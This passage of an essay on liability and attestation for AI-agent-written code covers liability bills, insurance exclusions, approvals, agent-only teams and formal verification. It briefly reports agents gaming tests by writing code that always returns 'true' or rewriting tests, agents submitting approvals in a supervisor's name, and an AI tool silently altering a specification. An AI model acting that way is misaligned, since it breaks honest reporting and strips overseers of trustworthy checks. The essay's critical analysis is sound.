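Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

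The SAFE AI Act's bipartisan sponsors published an outline in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the later discussion draft, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An agent that broke into another company's computers would be an obvious example. Clara's case is different because the agent did what Ada asked, though badly, and two companies then put the result on her phone. A court could read "action" broadly enough to include writing a faulty formula, but that seems a stretch.

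*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims. States could adopt stronger protections. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed.

Congress could instead give AI companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their practices, an approach that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes. This might encourage companies to report problems early, but someone in Clara's position could lose the chance to sue a defendant who can afford to pay damages.

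### What the AI company and the insurers will pay

Ada's employer probably won't recover much of the cost under its contract with the AI company. Since 2023, several large AI companies have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, but this indemnity doesn't cover lawsuits from people injured by the code.

Business terms for AI services also tend to disclaim warranties and cap the provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. If Ada's firm pays €40,000 a year for its agents and owes Clara €150,000, it would recover at most €40,000 under such a cap, even if it could prove a breach of contract, and would have to pay the other €110,000 itself. Some terms also require the customer to reimburse the provider if a third party sues over the customer's product.

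A contract between the firm and the AI company can't take away Clara's rights, because she never signed it. If she wins, the contract affects how the two companies split the damages. A small firm can rarely negotiate these terms, but this one chose to use the agent and was better placed than the AI company to test an insulin calculator.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model law that would void contracts in which frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, shift their liability to other businesses. Developers, distributors and deployers could each be liable to the victim for the full amount, but would ultimately split it according to their contribution to the harm. The Institute for Law & AI similarly recommends that Congress consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities. These proposals would help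 Ada's employer more than Clara, who can already sue a solvent seller in Europe.

Insurance may pay instead, if the policy covers code written by agents. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

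These exclusions are optional for insurers, and courts will have to decide how far they reach. The insulin app contains no AI, but an insurer might argue that Clara's injury arose out of generative AI because an agent wrote the calculation. An Assisted-by trailer would then be evidence for the insurer. The record of authorship has almost no effect on Clara's claim in Europe, but it could determine whether the insurer or the firm pays her. A firm that uses agents should ask its insurer about these exclusions before anyone gets hurt. It shouldn't remove the trailers to avoid the problem, because hiding how it writes its software could give the insurer another reason to refuse payment.

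### Does an approval change who pays?

Who approved a change usually doesn't affect who is liable. Under the EU directive, the seller is liable for a defective app whether Ben approved the change, an agent approved it through his account, or nobody did. A missing approval also doesn't make a safe product defective. Ada's commit signature and the build service's provenance may help Clara connect the faulty calculation to a company, but she can already sue the seller named on the app.

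In an American negligence case, the same records can affect whether Clara wins, and having more approvals on file won't necessarily protect a firm. An approval with detailed comments and a test of several time zones is evidence that the firm took care. An approval given ten seconds after Ben opened a 900-line change suggests that it didn't. The approvals that agents submitted in their supervisor's name at Bashi AI would be worse, because a lawyer could use them to challenge the reliability of the company's other records.

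A sign-off has even less effect, because it concerns the right to contribute the code and not whether the code works. The Linux kernel project also expects submitters to take full responsibility, but that is a rule between contributors and the project, and a maintainer who breaks the project's rules may lose her commit access. A court is unlikely to treat the rule as a volunteer's promise to compensate patients injured by devices that run Linux, particularly since the kernel's licence disclaims warranties, though no court appears to have decided the point. A company that sells a dangerous product may have to pay for the injuries it causes.

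An attestation made to a customer as a promise can change who pays for harm. Suppose Ada's employer guaranteed in its contract with the seller that a qualified person would review every change to the dose calculation. If the records show that an agent submitted Ben's approval while he was asleep, the employer has broken that promise. The seller would still have to compensate Clara, but it could have a strong contract claim to recover the money from the employer, unless it had waived that right.

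## Whether only humans should attest

Clara can recover her losses whether or not Ben read the insulin calculation, so compensation alone is a weak reason to insist on human approvals. People who insist on them want an approver who thought about the change, can explain it later, and has something to lose if the change was wrong. Agents can now carry out every step of an approval, and projects and companies disagree about whether to let them.

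### Four positions

The strictest position is that only humans may attest. The Linux kernel documentation applies this rule to sign-offs, and nuclear quality rules apply it to checking the software itself. At Idaho National Laboratory, Bhave and colleagues work under a quality plan that requires an independent human reviewer. An agent can't replace that reviewer, even if its job is to look for faults in another agent's work. The best argument for requiring a human is independence, because if similar models write the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can produce both a wrong formula and a test that confirms it.

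A second position is that machines should attest to facts and humans to judgments. SLSA roughly follows this division. It calls the hosting site's record of a revision "a statement of fact", which the site must make at the time of the change, but it requires two trusted persons to agree to the change. A machine is better placed to attest to a hash or a timestamp, because Ben could only copy the number from his screen. But a person has to decide whether the shop should limit its customers at all.

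Others want the organisation to attest, with no individual vouching for a particular change. The American software form and the EU declaration both work this way, because the person who signs does so for the company. SLSA partly does too, since an organisation that adopts its source levels makes claims about how it manages a branch from a given revision onward and must document what its controls mean. An organisation outlasts its employees, sets the pace of their work, and usually has more money than they do.

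Under the most permissive position, agents may approve changes, at least low-risk ones. GitHub already offers this through Copilot's reviewer, which administrators can restrict to certain files. Human attention is scarce, and a machine approval of a help page, labelled as such, is more informative than approval from a person who didn't read it.

### Companies that ship unread code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' systems, has publicly gone further than that. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a three-person team he co-founded there in July 2025, whose rules forbid humans from writing or reviewing the code. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, describes a way of working in which "no human even looks at the code".

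The team first relied on ordinary tests, but its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. It built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. A language model helps judge the results, and the team measures what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user.

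If 985 of 1,000 runs of the shop's order system satisfied the judge, the score would be 98.5%. It would be just as high if the rate limiter locked out the warehouse, unless somebody had written a warehouse scenario. People at StrongDM therefore still make important judgments when they choose the scenarios.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product in five months. Agents reviewed one another's work and often merged it. People could review a change but didn't have to. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each one would have taken an engineer about 53 minutes a day, so at that stage the team would have had time to read its code.

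ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) reports that the team does no human code review and has reached 70 pull requests a week. If that is per engineer, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 17.5 hours of each engineer's week. ZenML gives the earlier rate as 3.5 pull requests a week rather than 3.5 a day, but Lopopolo's total of 1,500 fits the daily rate much better.

Lopopolo defends light checks by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but says such checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. The argument is plausible for a product with a few hundred internal users, but nobody can correct an insulin dose after Clara has taken it. Lopopolo also warns that the results may not carry over to projects without similar investment. The agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until the team automated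 the cleanup. McCarthy and Lopopolo show that a team can work this way, but neither says how many faults reached users, so we can't judge from their accounts how safe it is.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that a model judging another model's code may share its blind spots. It adds that even if StrongDM truthfully told a customer how it made its software, the customer couldn't evaluate the answer, because no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. It treats liability as an open question when nobody has looked at the code. That seems too pessimistic for injuries in the EU, where strict liability doesn't depend on whether anyone looked. Its more worrying prediction is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

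### Is an attestation a promise?

The argument for letting only humans attest has three premises: attesting means making oneself answerable, being answerable requires the ability to explain and to bear consequences, and agents can do neither.

The best support for the idea of answerability comes from the philosopher Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), which argues that telling somebody something gives them a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. If Ada sees Ben install the limiter on his own website, she has evidence that he thinks it works. If he tells her that it works, he also takes responsibility for the truth of what she comes to believe, and she has a right to complain if he was wrong.

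Philosopher Peter Graham's review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the theory in more detail. Moran distinguishes believing what one says from having the reasons one claims to have. By the second standard, Ben is insincere if he approves the limiter after ten seconds, even if he believes it is fine and is right.

Moran also thinks that people who overhear a promise can rely on it. Graham compares this to speed limits, which only the police can enforce but which give every driver a reason to expect others to slow down. Likewise, a customer who learns that Ben approved a change has some reason to trust it, although only Ben's employer can discipline him.

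But Graham doubts that all telling works like this. Small children tell us where their toys are without taking on any such responsibility. He also rejects Moran's suggestion that evidence becomes suspect once we learn that somebody produced it deliberately, since they may have done so for our benefit. For example, a build service produces provenance so that customers can check a file, and that provenance is useful if the service is reliable, whether or not anyone can blame the service.

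Another critic, Putriningrum, argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that a speaker's assurance is weak support by itself. Ben's willingness to take the blame doesn't make him competent or give him time to read the code. His approval is worth most when customers also have evidence of both.

Sign-offs, approvals and promises to answer for the code need an attester who can be held answerable, but a record of which commit a server compiled does not. This favours letting machines attest to facts and reserving only judgments for humans.

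### Who can explain and bear consequences?

The second premise requires more of human approvers than its supporters may want. Matthias says in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that holding people responsible means either expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or treating them as fair targets for reactions such as blame and praise. Either way, they must have had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. An agent fails this test, but so does Ben if he had two minutes to review 900 lines. A company may do better than either, since it can keep records, change its procedures and pay.

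The third premise is strongest on consequences, because revoking an agent's key leaves any loss with the people who relied on the agent. A legislature could require insurance for every agent, but a person or company would have to buy it.

The premise is weaker when it comes to explanation. A model can probably describe the refill code more clearly than Ada can, but without a log, a model in a new session can only guess why an earlier session chose ten tokens a second. People also forget and invent reasons afterwards, so better records could narrow this difference, though they wouldn't give the agent anything to lose.

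Matthias expects learning machines to create a "responsibility gap". He imagines a lift that learns from a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody else had enough control to deserve the blame. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

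Matthias dismisses the idea of having a human expert check every decision in a footnote, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. Similarly, in a shop with 200 agent-written changes a day, reading every change properly could use up much of the time that the agents saved.

Still, unlike his lift, which changes its behaviour while people are riding in it, rate_limit.py stays the same until somebody edits it. So the shop can read the file, test it and hold it back, however unpredictable the agent was. If nobody looked, that is usually because the shop decided not to, and someone can explain that decision.

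Philosophers have since distinguished the lack of anyone to blame from other gaps, such as the lack of anyone who must explain what happened or prevent it next time. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the agent's choice of ten tokens, but the shop can still require Ada to explain what she asked for and the platform team to make sure the next limit gets tested against real traffic.

### The moral crumple zone

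Requiring a human to approve everything can harm that human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the system is protected at the expense of the nearest human.

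One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for. Public discussion focused on their mistakes, and Elish thinks it paid too little attention to the automation that had left them unprepared.

Ben could end up in the same position. Suppose he has to approve all 200 changes in a day, at 2.4 minutes each, and one of them brings down the shop. The records show that he approved it, the shop dismisses him, and the agents submit another 200 changes the next morning. Every change had human approval, but Ben had little chance of finding the fault. I think this defeats any rule that requires only a human name. Defenders of better rules have three replies.

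The shop could limit how much Ben approves. If he reviews for two hours a day and spends 15 minutes on each change, he can approve eight, and the rest would have to wait or go through without his name on them. This would slow the shop down, and it bought the agents for speed. The shop would also need to limit the size of each change, or the agents' work will arrive in eight very large ones.

Ben also needs the power to block a merge, and a manager who overrules him should have to put her own name on the change. This would bring him closer to the position of an engineer in responsible charge, who controls the decisions she seals, though the agent would still make most of the decisions before Ben reviews them. The shop shouldn't punish him for delays, because a reviewer who risks his bonus by refusing will refuse less often.

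The third reply is to make the firm liable, which the law often does already. This protects Ben from having to compensate customers but not from losing his job. Promising never to discipline reviewers would go too far the other way, because an assurance means less if nobody can complain about it.

A narrower approval would be fairer. If Ben writes "I checked the limit against last month's customer traffic", the shop can hold him to that, and customers don't have to guess what he did. He wouldn't be answering for the warehouse, and it would be clear before the merge that his approval didn't cover it.

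### Claims that anyone can recheck

Some claims need no trusted signer, because anyone who doubts them can repeat the work. One is the claim that a file was built from particular source code, if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce an identical file. The shop has to publish its source code, the exact versions of its compiler and libraries, and the build commands. It also has to remove accidental differences between builds, such as a timestamp inside the file. A customer whose own build matches no longer has to take the build service's word for the file's origin. She still has to trust the compiler, since a compromised one could put the same back door into both copies.

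Tests are easy to repeat too, but each covers only the cases it tries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, contrasts them with proofs, which make claims about all cases. The rate limiter is simple enough to show how a proof works. Suppose a bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second, and each accepted request uses one. The number of accepted requests, N, in any period of t seconds then satisfies:

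```
N ≤ B + r × t
```

The bucket has at most B tokens when the period starts and gains at most r × t more, so at most B + r × t requests can be accepted. With a capacity of 50 and ten new tokens a second, a customer gets at most 50 + 600 = 650 requests through in any minute.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A programmer can use Lean or Rocq to state a rule that the code must obey, and an agent can write a proof that the code obeys it. A small program called a proof checker then tests the proof. If the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent has to try again, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or even know who it was.

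However, a limiter that refuses every request also obeys the rule, since N is then zero. StrongDM's agents found a similar loophole when they wrote code that always returned "true". The programmer has to add a second rule requiring the limiter to accept a request whenever the customer has a token left. A limiter that locked out the warehouse would still obey both rules.

Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, covering 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. These tests can't try every possible input, but Claude proved that the test programs would handle every input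 up to a set size.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs took a few weeks and cover 239 places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude patched the bugs it found. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length in its title, while Keles puts it at a billion lines. Either is too long for anyone to review by hand, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary.

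The proofs concern compiled programs, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. But they rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use other kinds of processor, so the proofs don't directly cover the files that most companies run. They also don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library that always returned the wrong date could still pass if it never crashed.

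Bugs can also occur in code that a proof doesn't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a program verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors, but the test found two bugs elsewhere, including an unexpected one in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification describes what people want. Their employer sells verification services, but their examples are convincing. When researchers asked Claude to model how the etcd database keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method. The resulting specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd.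 Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

In another example, the researchers gave an AI tool the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool translated the statement for a proof checker but made x a whole number without flagging the change. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

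A rule such as "never crash" is harder to get wrong than a more ambitious specification, because a person can read it and see what it means. The more ambitious ones need someone to vouch for them. Keles observes that people used to trust the label "formally verified" partly because researchers' reputations depended on it and their peers examined the work. AI now produces far more proofs than those experts can examine.

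Proofs therefore reduce what a human has to judge. Ben could check two short rules about the token bucket instead of 900 lines of code. He would still have to decide whether ten tokens a second is the right rate, and whether the shop wants a limit at all.

### One faulty change under each position

Suppose the limiter goes live set to ten tokens a second and rejects most of the warehouse's requests that night. The tests passed, the build record is accurate, and the code follows both rules. Four hundred orders ship late, and the shop refunds a €5 delivery fee on each, €2,000 in all.

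| Position | Who is named | Who could have stopped it | Who can explain it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans attest | Ada and Ben | Ben, if he had time and thought of the warehouse | Ada, about the request; Ben, only if he really reviewed it | The shop |
| Machines attest to facts, humans to judgments | The test and build services for their records; Ada and Ben for the limit | Ada or Ben, with the limit set out as a decision | Ada and Ben, about why they accepted ten; the services' records, about what ran | The shop |
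| The organisation attests | The shop | Whoever the shop gave the job, if anyone | A manager, about the process; perhaps nobody, about the limit | The shop |
| Agents may approve | The reviewing agent, and ideally whoever authorised it | The agent, if somebody had written down the warehouse's needs; whoever let it approve this kind of change | The agent's logs, in part; whoever authorised it, about the permission | The shop |

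The shop pays in every row, so the choice between the positions has to depend on the other columns. Reserving attestation for humans gives investigators two names, but it doesn't ensure that either person thought about the limit. Leaving attestation to the organisation puts responsibility on the party that sets the pace of work, but the limit may never become anyone's job.

Separating facts from judgments seems the best of the four for this change. Ben wouldn't spend time confirming that the tests ran, and he would be asked about the choice of ten tokens instead of having to notice it in the code. He might still forget the warehouse. The arrangement also works only for as many decisions as Ada and Ben can properly consider, so the organisation is responsible for their workload and for any change it lets through unread.

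Agents could approve some of those unread changes, provided the record shows that an agent approved them. SLSA lets an organisation add its own labels, with names that begin "ORG_SOURCE_", to the hosting site's summary of a revision. The shop could use one to mark changes that an agent approved under its low-risk rule. Those changes wouldn't meet SLSA's two-person requirement unless a robot exception applied, but customers could see how the shop had approved them.

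The shop would also have to define "low-risk", and the size of a change is a poor guide. Lowering the refill rate from ten to one changes a single number but could block most of the shop's customers. It would be safer to classify changes by what the code controls, so that changes to help pages count as low-risk and changes to orders and payments don't. Agents shouldn't classify their own changes. A named person should set the rule and have the authority to revise it after a mistake.
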